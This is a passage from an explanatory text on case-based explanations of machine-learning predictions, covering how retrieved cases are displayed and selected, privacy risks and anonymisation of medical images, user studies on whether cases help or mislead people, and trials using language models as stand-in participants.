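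Plain headings such as "what the model predicted" and "what the breath test found" should mostly keep people from confusing the two outcome columns. If a filter has made every prediction the same, one line above the table can replace the prediction column. A more serious problem is that a few cases may contain no errors by luck. If the model is wrong about one similar person in ten, five cases will include no error 59% of the time. A count over more neighbours, such as "the model was right about 41 of the 50 most similar people", would be much better evidence of the model's accuracy for such people.

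A mismatch also doesn't always mean that the model failed. For F, the mistake is in the record.

### Order, and how the program chose the cases

Many readers look only briefly, so the first case probably matters most. Putting the most convincing case first makes the prediction look as strong as possible, and putting all the "under" cases last means few people will see them. Ordering cases by similarity, whatever their class, is fairer and lets readers infer a case's relative similarity from its position. Attributes should appear in the same order for every case, with the most important at the top.

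The display should also show how the program chose the cases and from how many. For the 70 kg query, A, B and D are the three nearest of all seven drinkers and also the three nearest of the four who were over the limit. The fact that all three were over is evidence only if the program searched all seven, because a search of the four could not have returned anyone under the limit. Both searches would produce the same display without a line such as "the three most similar of seven people, over or under the limit".

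### Long texts

A text is often too long to show whole, so the developer has to pick an excerpt. The natural choice is the passage that contributed most to the case's similarity, if there is one, with the full text available on request. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, retrieve similar biographies by comparing how often each of up to 5,000 words occurs. The similarity then comes from the whole text, so any excerpt gives only part of the reason for the match.

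Highlighting words is another option, though its benefits are hard to interpret. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses a study in which people tried to detect deceptive texts. Seeing the two nearest neighbours improved their decisions, as did highlighting the important words, but highlighting random words also helped. Better decisions with highlighted text therefore don't prove that the program highlighted the right words.

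### Images with matched parts

With two photos side by side, a reader may not know which parts the network treats as alike. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, draw a box around an important part of the query and another around the matching part of a training photo. Their main method takes four steps:

1. It divides the network's last convolutional layer into a grid, in which each position corresponds to an area of the photo.
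2. It finds the position that contributes most to the predicted class.
3. It retrieves the 50 nearest training photos and searches their grids for the position with the closest embedding. It considers only positions at least a fifth as important as the most important one in the same photo.
4. It draws the two boxes.

Unlike ProtoPNet, this method works on an already trained network, so it does not reduce its accuracy. In one example, the network classified a pot pie decorated with lemons as a lemon. The boxes linked a lemon on the pie to the pulp of a lemon in a training photo, which makes the error easy to understand.

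A box may still mark a part that the prediction didn't depend on. When the researchers covered the most important region of photos from ImageNet, the network's score for its original class changed little, whichever method had picked the region. They suggest that these photos contain many objects the network can use.

Kenny, Delaney and Keane also tested the boxes on 163 people, who rated from 1 to 5 whether the network's label was correct. Each person saw 24 misclassified photos, half of them with boxes, and eight correctly classified ones as attention checks. People were undecided about seven of the errors, including the pie. One of the two sets of photos contained four of these seven, and their average rating was 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without. The obvious errors in that set averaged 1.37 with boxes and 1.38 without.

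The researchers conclude that boxes appropriately calibrate people's judgement of ambiguous photos. That is plausible for the pie, which does have lemons on it. But the result comes from four photos that the researchers chose after seeing the ratings, and the p-value of 0.036 would be about 0.07 in an ordinary two-sided test. The study also can't show whether boxes help people distinguish right predictions from wrong ones, because all the analysed predictions were wrong by the official labels.

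### Text generated around a case

Nugent and Cunningham generate a written justification from the retrieved case and the local weights described earlier. A template first lists the attributes in order of importance, leaving out any whose weight is below a threshold. The program then puts each difference between the query and the case into the local linear model and reports whether the difference raises or lowers the predicted blood alcohol.

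In one example, the query is a 79 kg man who drank 9.9 units over 200 minutes and has a predicted alcohol level of 26. The retrieved case is a 70 kg man who drank 9.6 units over 270 minutes and had a level of 21. The explanation given with the retrieved case is that this man drank less and over a longer time, both of which lower his level.

The explanation doesn't mention that he weighed 9 kg less, which should *raise* his blood alcohol level. Nugent and Cunningham say that this difference did not contribute significantly. Yet their next example mentions a difference of only 5 kg, between two men who drank 4.9 units each. The network may have given weight little effect in the first example, but the reader sees only the differences that fit the explanation. It would be more candid to add a line such as "he also weighed 9 kg less, which had little effect".

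The method works well for case B. The formula assumed earlier predicts a reading of 60 for the query, and the text could be: "B drank 3 units less, which lowers the reading by about 15, and weighed 6 kg more, which lowers it by about 5. B was still over the limit." A reader can subtract both amounts from 60 to get about 40, just above the limit of 36.

### Two neighbours in a prompt

The reader of a case can also be a language model. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley test whether language models can stand in for people in studies of explanations, and one of their tasks is to predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. The prompt names the nine attributes, gives five labelled examples, and then presents the new person and the AI's prediction. It continues with the two nearest neighbours from the training data. Filled in for the drinkers, the sentence for each neighbour would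 look like this:

> The first nearest neighbor is [13, 70], its label is "over", and the AI's prediction of this nearest neighbor is "over".

The prompt then asks for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer.

This pattern shows both the true label and the AI's prediction for each neighbour, which is the most important thing to get right. Otherwise it is close to a raw row of data, because the model has to match each value to an attribute name given earlier and calculate the differences itself. The prompt also leaves out how similar the neighbours are.

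The predictions may also make the AI look more accurate than it is. The neighbours come from its training data, so it was probably right about most of them. The researchers chose the new people so that the AI would be right about only 62.5% of them, and a reader who judged it by its record on the neighbours would probably trust it too much.

### A study of four layouts

Gates, Leake and Wilkerson (2023), in *Cases are King*, tested how the presentation of a case affects people's opinion of the explanation. They used 85 records from the Dublin drinkers, and 89 people completed the study. Each person saw 12 predictions, with one of four layouts each time:

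- the nearest case alone
- the nearest case with a table of similarities and differences
- the nearest case with the same information as text
- the most similar case over the limit and the most similar case under it

For each prediction, participants rated on a scale of 1 to 5 whether the explanation gave good information about the system's decision-making, whether it was convincing, and whether they would trust the system's future decisions. The researchers expected the nearest case alone to do worst. Instead, the layout with a counterexample did. The table shows how many people gave each of the other layouts a higher average rating than the counterexample layout, and how many did the opposite. (It pools three groups of participants, and the remaining people rated the two layouts equally.)

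| Layout | Good information | Convincing | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case alone | 41 to 20 | 50 to 19 | 45 to 20 |
| Case with table | 50 to 21 | 49 to 23 | 47 to 23 |
| Case with text | 47 to 23 | 43 to 25 | 42 to 24 |

People rated all four layouts favourably on average, and the differences between them were modest. Gates and colleagues say that a table of similarities is helpful on all three measures, but it was significantly better only than the counterexample layout. The case alone, the table and the text did not differ significantly. They expect help with judging similarity to matter more in fields that readers know less well than drinking.

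These results don't show that counterexamples make explanations worse. About half of the 12 predictions were wrong, the researchers did not tell participants which, and a good counterexample should make people less convinced by a wrong prediction. Ratings depended on whether the prediction was right, but the researchers don't report whether any layout made errors easier to spot. They mention an earlier study by Doyle and colleagues in which counterexamples had little effect overall but were useful when people thought the recommendation was incorrect.

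The study also tested whether showing people the retrieval process helps. Some participants filled in a form, while others answered a series of questions that gradually narrowed the search. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. But neither version told people what the final cases had in common or how many other cases there were, so the result is not evidence against adding a line with that information.

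### Cases that are people's records

Many explanations risk exposing only the person in the query, but a case-based explanation exposes somebody else, who may not know about it. *SoK: Taming the Triangle* (2023), a review of fairness, interpretability and privacy, points out that such explanations reveal training records outright, and that an attacker can use those records to find more.

The attack is easy to carry out on the seven drinkers. Suppose the system shows the three nearest cases for any query. The 70 kg query reveals A, B and D. Entering B's values as a new query reveals C, entering C's reveals G, and entering G's reveals E. These four queries reveal six of the seven records. An attacker who knows someone's details can also enter them and see whether an identical record comes back.

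In a table, replacing exact values with ranges makes people harder to identify, but has the drawback already described. Images are harder to protect. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature of medical chest X-ray data* that a neural network can recognise a patient from a chest X-ray, much like from a fingerprint. An attacker first needs another image of the patient, for instance from a stolen CD.

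Montenegro, Silva and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis*, require an anonymised case to be understandable to a person, not reveal who the patient is, and keep the signs of disease that make it an explanation. They tested several methods on photos of irises, using one network to recognise the patient and another to recognise glaucoma. The last column gives the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the network misses glaucoma or detects it where there is none.

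| Treatment of the photo | Patient recognised | Glaucoma recognition (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 0.88 |
| Slight blur | 69.4% | 0.88 |
| Heavy blur | 19.4% | 0.33 |
| Average of 12 patients | 0.9% | 0.33 |
| Identity of another patient with the same diagnosis | 1.8% | 0.76 |

Heavy blurring destroyed most of the evidence, and the network still recognised one patient in five. Replacing the patient's identity kept much more of the evidence, but the network then recognised the replacement patient 78% of the time, so the method protected the original patient but exposed another.

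Montenegro and Cardoso (2023), in *Anonymizing medical case-based explanations through disentanglement*, avoid this by inventing the new identity. Their network converts an image into three lists of numbers, one for the patient's identity, one for the disease and one for everything else. A second network generates an identity unlike those of the real patients, and the first network rebuilds the image with that identity.

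On chest X-rays, anonymisation reduced recognition of the original patient from 77.2% to 10.6%. The remaining 10.6% is less concerning because the recogniser also matched about 14% of images to an unrelated patient. A disease classifier was right about 78.4% of the anonymised images and 81.7% of the originals. However, the recogniser seems to be the same one that guided the training, so a different one might identify patients better.

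These tests also provide little information about whether the image is still good evidence. As Montenegro and colleagues acknowledge about an earlier method, getting the same classification doesn't guarantee that the image keeps every feature relevant to the diagnosis. The diagnosis comes from a real patient, but the X-ray no longer exactly matches any patient's. A doctor who compares it with the query has to trust that the second model preserved the right details, which removes one of the main reasons for using real cases. The developer should at least run the diagnostic model on the altered image as well. If the prediction changes, the image no longer shows how the model treats the original case.

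An entirely synthetic case is even weaker evidence, because it has no patient and therefore no outcome. Its label is only the class that the developer asked the generator to produce. Such an image could illustrate what a disease typically looks like, as a prototype does, but ten such images would not count as ten pieces of evidence.

Synthetic cases are not automatically private, and *Pioneering new paths*, a review of generative models in neurology, calls the belief that they are a common misconception. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) reduces the privacy risk by rejecting synthetic scans whose internal representation is too close to a real patient's, but states that this is not a formal guarantee. If the reader is a radiologist who is already allowed to see the hospital's records, showing the original scan avoids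 the problem.

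## How to test whether a case is informative

A case is *informative* if seeing it makes the reader more likely to get something right. A researcher can test this with three kinds of task:

- *Predicting the model*: the reader says what the model will output for a new input.
- *Spotting errors*: the reader accepts the model's right predictions and rejects its wrong ones.
- *Deciding*: the reader gives their own answer, and the researcher checks it against the true label.

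A case can also make a reader worse at these tasks. Someone who has seen F's misprinted record will probably expect the classifier to return "over" for similar people, but it returns "under".

A convincing case makes the reader more likely to accept a prediction, which is a different thing. Suppose a researcher shows people equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, with these invented results:

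| | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No case | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Convincing case | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| Informative case | 80% | 30% | 75% |

The convincing case raises both acceptance rates by the same amount, so people get no better at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. If the model were right 90% of the time, the same case would still raise correct judgements from 68% to 84%, because accepting more predictions is enough to raise the score. A reader who accepted every prediction would score 90%. Researchers should therefore report the two acceptance rates separately.

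Many studies measure only whether people find a case convincing, like it or trust the system more. For example, Cummins and Bridge asked their 30 participants which case convinced them more, not which one helped them judge the prediction.

### What to compare the case with

The most obvious comparison is with people who see the model's prediction but no explanation. Comparing with people who see no prediction is worse, because the prediction alone could account for any improvement.

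Another group should see randomly chosen cases in the same layout. If random cases help as much as selected ones, the selection criterion adds nothing, even if examples are useful in general. This could happen, since highlighting random words helped people detect deceptive texts in the study described earlier. If the program selects only from the predicted class, the random cases should come from that class too, so that the comparison doesn't also test the class filter.

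The third comparison needs no participants. The researcher calculates how often a reader would be right by copying the true label of the nearest other case. Copying gives the right label for five of the seven drinkers and the wrong one for B and F. If readers who saw the nearest case also got five out of seven right, they might only have copied. A higher score would mean they had noticed something more, such as an important difference between the case and the query.

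### Cases against rules

Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003) compared cases with rules in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, which Gates and Leake believe was the first study of its kind. The 37 participants saw predictions of whether drinkers were over the limit, each with a case, a rule or no explanation, and rated how convincing it was. Cases scored significantly better than rules.

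The study has a proper no-explanation control, but it measures how convincing predictions are, not whether the cases are informative. A case that made wrong predictions more convincing would also have raised the score. Nugent and Cunningham later described the result cautiously, saying that cases are more convincing than rules "in some domains".

In *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, Doyle and Cunningham found that doctors got more use from a system that advises on treating bronchiolitis when it explained its advice. The explanations combined a past case with a written justification and an estimate of the system's confidence, so the result doesn't show how much the case contributed. Preferences also seem to depend on the field. Gates and colleagues report that people in a study by Doyle and Cunningham's group favoured cases chosen by explanation utility for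 bronchiolitis, but not for blood alcohol.

Warren and colleagues tested what people learn about blood alcohol from counterfactual and causal explanations. Participants studied examples and then made predictions about new ones. Kenny and colleagues report that people who had seen counterfactuals got 63.6% right, compared with 61.4% for causal explanations and 59.0% for the control group. The 4.6-point gain from counterfactuals over the control group is small, but it is an improvement in people's actual performance. Gates and colleagues say the study raised concerns that people overestimate their own understanding of causes, which is a good reason not to rely on their ratings.

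### The study with incomes and biographies

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) measured people's decisions directly in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Half of their 26 participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, given nine attributes such as age, occupation and weekly hours. The other half read short online biographies and chose one of five professions. The researchers trained a random forest for each task, which correctly predicted 80.8% of incomes and 75.4% of professions on held-out data.

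Each participant went through three stages:

1. They practised on five people and learned the right answers.
2. They judged 16 new people without any help from the AI.
3. They judged the same 16 people again, in a different order, with the AI's predictions and explanations, and thought aloud as they did so.

In the last stage, eight of the predictions came with LIME feature scores, shown as bars or highlighted words. The other eight came with the two nearest neighbours from the training data, each with its true label and the AI's prediction for it. Copying the nearest neighbour's true label would have given 63% accuracy on incomes and 60% on professions.

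The researchers deliberately included many errors, so the AI was right about only 10 of the 16 people in each participant's set (62.5%). The table shows how often participants were right. The columns for right and wrong AI predictions come from adding up the counts Chen and colleagues publish.

| Task and help | All people | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes, no AI | 61.1% | 73.1% | 41.0% |
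| Incomes, feature scores | 60.6% | 86.2% | 17.9% |
| Incomes, two neighbours | 71.1% | 90.8% | 38.5% |
| Professions, no AI | 60.0% | 67.7% | 47.4% |
| Professions, feature scores | 64.4% | 89.2% | 23.1% |
| Professions, two neighbours | 71.2% | 84.6% | 48.7% |

People shown feature scores followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Showing neighbours instead raised their accuracy by nearly as much or more when the AI was right, and barely lowered it when the AI was wrong. With neighbours, people also did better than they would have by copying the nearest neighbour's label or accepting every prediction.

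Participants never saw random cases, or the AI's prediction without an explanation. The stage without AI always came first, so some of the improvement could come from looking at the same people a second time. Compared with that stage, the overall gain from neighbours had a p-value of 0.07 for incomes and 0.04 for professions, and Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. The comparison between neighbours and feature scores is fairer, because participants saw them in random order.

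The advantage over the AI also depends on the AI making a large number of errors. If people behaved the same way at the AI's real error rates, those with neighbours would judge 80.7% of incomes and 75.8% of professions correctly, almost exactly the same as the AI alone. Those with feature scores would be right about 73% of the time in both tasks. So in ordinary use, the neighbours might only stop people from making the AI's answers worse.

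### When the model is wrong about both neighbours

Chen and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to neighbours that the AI had got wrong. The next table combines both tasks and groups the predictions by whether the AI was right about the two neighbours shown.

| AI's predictions for the neighbours | Predictions shown | Of these, wrong | Wrong predictions where the participant answered correctly |
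|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 126 | 33 (26%) | 9 |
| One right, one wrong | 59 | 22 (37%) | 5 |
| Both wrong | 23 | 23 (100%) | 20 |

In all 23 instances where the AI was wrong about both neighbours, it was also wrong about the query, and people usually answered correctly. Participants had been wrong without the AI in eight of these instances, and with it they got seven of the eight right. When the AI was wrong about the query but right about both neighbours, participants corrected only 2 of 20 wrong answers.

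A mixed pair, with one neighbour the AI got right and one it got wrong, gave no information about whether the prediction was right, since 37.5% of all predictions were wrong anyway. Two right neighbours were mildly reassuring but sometimes misleading. In 13 instances, the AI's prediction was wrong even though it was right about both neighbours, and the participant had answered correctly alone. In six of these, the participant gave up the correct answer.

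The recordings help explain why two failures had such an effect. Most participants noticed them, which made those who already disagreed with the AI more confident and led those who agreed to doubt themselves. But few people noticed when feature scores pointed weakly in both directions. Neighbours also helped people notice new features. One participant rejected the prediction "teacher" because the biography mentioned "sophisticated" art venues, as did the biographies of both neighbours, who were professors.

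A simpler explanation, though, is that people may have followed the neighbours' true labels without thinking about the AI's reliability. The income task has only two possible answers, so if the AI predicted the same answer for the query and both neighbours, and was wrong about both neighbours, their true labels contradicted its prediction for the query. One participant trusted the neighbours' true labels more than the AI's predictions. A researcher could test this explanation by showing some participants the neighbours' true labels but not the AI's predictions for those neighbours.

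A program could also use this warning without a human reader. On the income task, following the AI except when it was wrong about both neighbours would have given 75% accuracy, while participants reached 71%. This rule would be a useful fourth comparison because it shows how much of the cases' information people used. It may work less well elsewhere, because the 23 instances come from a small number of participants and some may involve the same people or biographies.

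The participants were also unusual. They were mostly engineers, data scientists and researchers, 73% had graduate degrees, and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning. They probably knew what it means when a model fails on similar inputs. Thinking aloud may have made them more careful.

Chen and colleagues expect neighbours to be particularly helpful to people who know little about the task. The five participants with the lowest scores without AI improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with neighbours. But people picked for their low scores tend to do better the next time anyway. These five would also have scored 62.5% by accepting every prediction.

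When asked which explanations they preferred, 11 participants chose feature scores, 10 chose neighbours and 5 had no preference. Seven of the 11 who preferred feature scores had done better with neighbours, so participants' preferences were a poor guide to which explanation helped them.

Disagreement among the cases can also discourage people. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of what users want from explanations, participants were easily confused when similar examples had different predictions. One complained of "too many choices". Developers who show such cases should probably add a line saying that disagreement is a reason for caution.

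### Studies in which examples misled people

According to Chen and colleagues, Wang and Yin found no evidence that examples improved decisions more than feature scores did. But Wang and Yin showed only examples that the model had got right, one from the predicted class and one from another class, so participants never saw the model fail on a similar case. If the warning from such failures matters as much as Chen and colleagues think, this selection could explain the result, though the two studies also differ in other ways.

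In a study by van der Waa and colleagues, which Dodge quotes, both rules and examples seemed to persuade people to follow advice even when it was wrong. Neither improved people's performance on the task compared with no explanation, though rules slightly improved their understanding of the system. This is strong evidence against assuming that examples help, because the study includes a comparison with no explanation, which Chen and colleagues' study does not.

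*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which experts were more easily misled when a wrong recommendation came with correct examples. The 2024 study compared AI suggestions alone with suggestions accompanied by examples, feature scores, or both. People relied on the AI more appropriately when the explanation contained examples than when it contained only feature scores. However, the study's researchers warn that high-quality examples can deceive, because people respond more strongly to the quality of examples than to that of feature scores.

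These results are compatible. A good match between the query and a case makes a prediction look right, and readers doubt it only when they see a contradiction, such as a wrong prediction or an unexpected label. The bird study is consistent with this, since five photos of the predicted species led people to accept most of the classifier's errors.

### Neighbours for images

In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could predict an image classifier's mistakes. Participants saw a labelled image and predicted whether the classifier would label it correctly. Some information about the image's nearest neighbours, as measured by the classifier's internal features, made their predictions more accurate. The improvement was related to how similar the neighbours were to the image.

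The neighbours may also have changed how participants classified the images themselves. It is useful for people to learn to predict that a network will mistake a fence for a heater, but not for them to start making the same mistake. Researchers should therefore ask people both what the model will answer and what the right answer is, because questions about the model alone would miss this side effect.

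Kenny, Ford and colleagues ran a larger study of post hoc examples in 2021, with 184 participants. According to Gates and colleagues' summary, the explanations mainly affected how people understood the model's misclassifications. However, understanding an error is different from noticing it, as the example of the misread handwritten 6 showed.

The HIVE study of prototype networks comes closest to comparing case-based explanations with heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that matter to the model. Chen and colleagues report that its participants accepted fewer wrong predictions with prototypes than with feature-based explanations. But the participants saw typical examples of each class, not the query's neighbours, and were explicitly asked to rate the similarity. Having to compare the images may have helped them as much as the prototypes did. The Kannada digit study also measured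 how well people spotted errors, but it compared two kinds of examples and had no group without examples.

### Whether people consider the explanation fair

Even if cases help the person making a decision, the person it affects may object to them. Binns and colleagues studied this with decisions about loans and insurance, among others, using four kinds of explanation. For the 70 kg drinker, they would look roughly like this:

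| Kind of explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| Case | "B drank 9 units and was over the limit." |
| Demographic | "All the people who drank at least 8 units were over the limit." |
| Input influence | "Units drunk count strongly towards 'over'." |
| Sensitivity | "If you had drunk 6 units, the prediction would have been 'under'." |

In the results that Dodge quotes, people who saw a case considered the decision less appropriate and the process less fair. For loans, they also thought the outcome was less deserved. Cases did consistently worse than sensitivity explanations and occasionally worse than the other types of explanation.

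Dodge and colleagues got a similar result in 2019 with explanations from a real model of reoffending. People judged case-based explanations the least fair. Some said the cases revealed little about how the algorithm reached its conclusion. Others thought there were too few identical people, or that too few of them had reoffended. One objected that the defendant "was compared to only 22 other identical individuals", of whom little more than half reoffended.

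These results are the first part of Dodge's argument against case-based explanation. Dodge also argues that a case only describes the context of a decision, and gives the bank robber Willie Sutton as an example. Asked why he robbed banks, Sutton supposedly replied, "That's where the money is." His reply is a fact about banks, but it doesn't reveal what he wanted or why robbing them would be a good idea. Likewise, a similar case doesn't show how the model works or justify its decision. Deciding whether a system is fit for use requires strong evidence, and Dodge thinks cases are too weak.

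Binns and colleagues found the effect mainly when the same person saw several kinds of explanation. A defender of cases can reply that it may not apply to someone who receives a single letter about a loan and has nothing to compare it with.

Low fairness ratings may also mean that the explanation worked. A bare majority among 22 people is weak support for predicting that somebody will reoffend, and participants who objected to the prediction had understood how weak the evidence was.

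Dodge prefers explanations that involve the decision boundary, such as sensitivity explanations, and says that cases essentially ignore it. This is true of nearest neighbours but not of marginal cases such as B. A sensitivity explanation describes only the model's behaviour, so a model that was wrong about everyone could produce an equally clear one. No explanation of a single decision can establish that a system is fit for use; that requires error rates on many held-out cases.

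None of these replies removes the objection that a person's treatment should not depend on what strangers did. The title of the study by Binns and colleagues quotes a participant who called it "reducing a human being to a percentage". Like the argument from precedent, cases are easier to defend when a model predicts the result of a breath test than when it predicts reoffending. The objection applies to any model trained on other people's records, even if its explanations don't mention them. Cases make this dependence visible, which may be why people dislike case-based explanations.

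### Language models as stand-in participants

Testing explanations on people is slow and expensive, so Kenny and colleagues tried using language models as participants. In a study published in November 2026, they rebuilt five earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues, and ran them on 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus. The original materials were not available, so they reconstructed the income task with an older census dataset.

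Each language model judged 416 people under three conditions: with no AI prediction, with a prediction and feature scores, and with a prediction and two neighbours in the prompt format described earlier. Kenny and colleagues then ranked the conditions by the models' accuracy and compared this ranking with the one for human participants, who were most accurate with neighbours, second most accurate without a prediction and least accurate with feature scores.

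All 14 models agreed positively with the human ranking, and for eight of them the 95% interval was entirely above zero. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. With only three conditions and no ties, it has just four possible values:

| Language model's ranking, best to worst | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Neighbours, no AI, feature scores | 1 |
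| Neighbours, feature scores, no AI | 0.5 |
| No AI, neighbours, feature scores | 0.5 |
| Feature scores, neighbours, no AI | −0.5 |
| No AI, feature scores, neighbours | −0.5 |
| Feature scores, no AI, neighbours | −1 |

Half of the possible rankings therefore give a positive score, including one in which neighbours made the language model less accurate than no AI. Four models matched the human ranking exactly, one had a tie and scored 0.87, and nine scored 0.5. Fourteen positive scores would be very unlikely if each model ranked the conditions at random. But the models have similar training and several come from the same company, so their results are not independent.

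The human ranking is also uncertain. It comes from 13 people, whose accuracy was 61.1% without AI and 60.6% with feature scores. A language model that ranked these two conditions in the opposite order might be closer to the truth than one that matched the human ranking exactly. The intervals don't reflect this uncertainty because they treat the human ranking as fixed.

Across four of the studies, more language models reproduced a difference between conditions when the difference among people was larger (a correlation of 0.54). The models are therefore least dependable as stand-ins for people in close comparisons, which need the most human participants. They were also of little use on the biography task, where they did so well without help that explanations could hardly improve their answers.

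A developer could still use language models for a first round of tests, trying dozens of selection criteria and layouts and discarding those that don't help even a careful reader. The missing comparisons would also be easy to add. Kenny and colleagues didn't test any model on predictions with no explanation or with random cases, so their income result has the same gap as the original study. They suggest starting with about 100 trials, which recovered 93.4% of each model's own comparisons on average. That figure measures how stable a model's answers are, not whether people would give the same ones.

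Kenny and colleagues don't expect language models to replace user testing, and they recommend trying the most promising explanations on people. Asking one model many times does not reproduce the differences between experts and novices, or between careful and hurried readers. A language model also receives the whole prompt every time, while a tired loan officer may never look at the second neighbour. If a model rates an explanation as fair, that is no evidence that a person who was refused the loan would find it fair.
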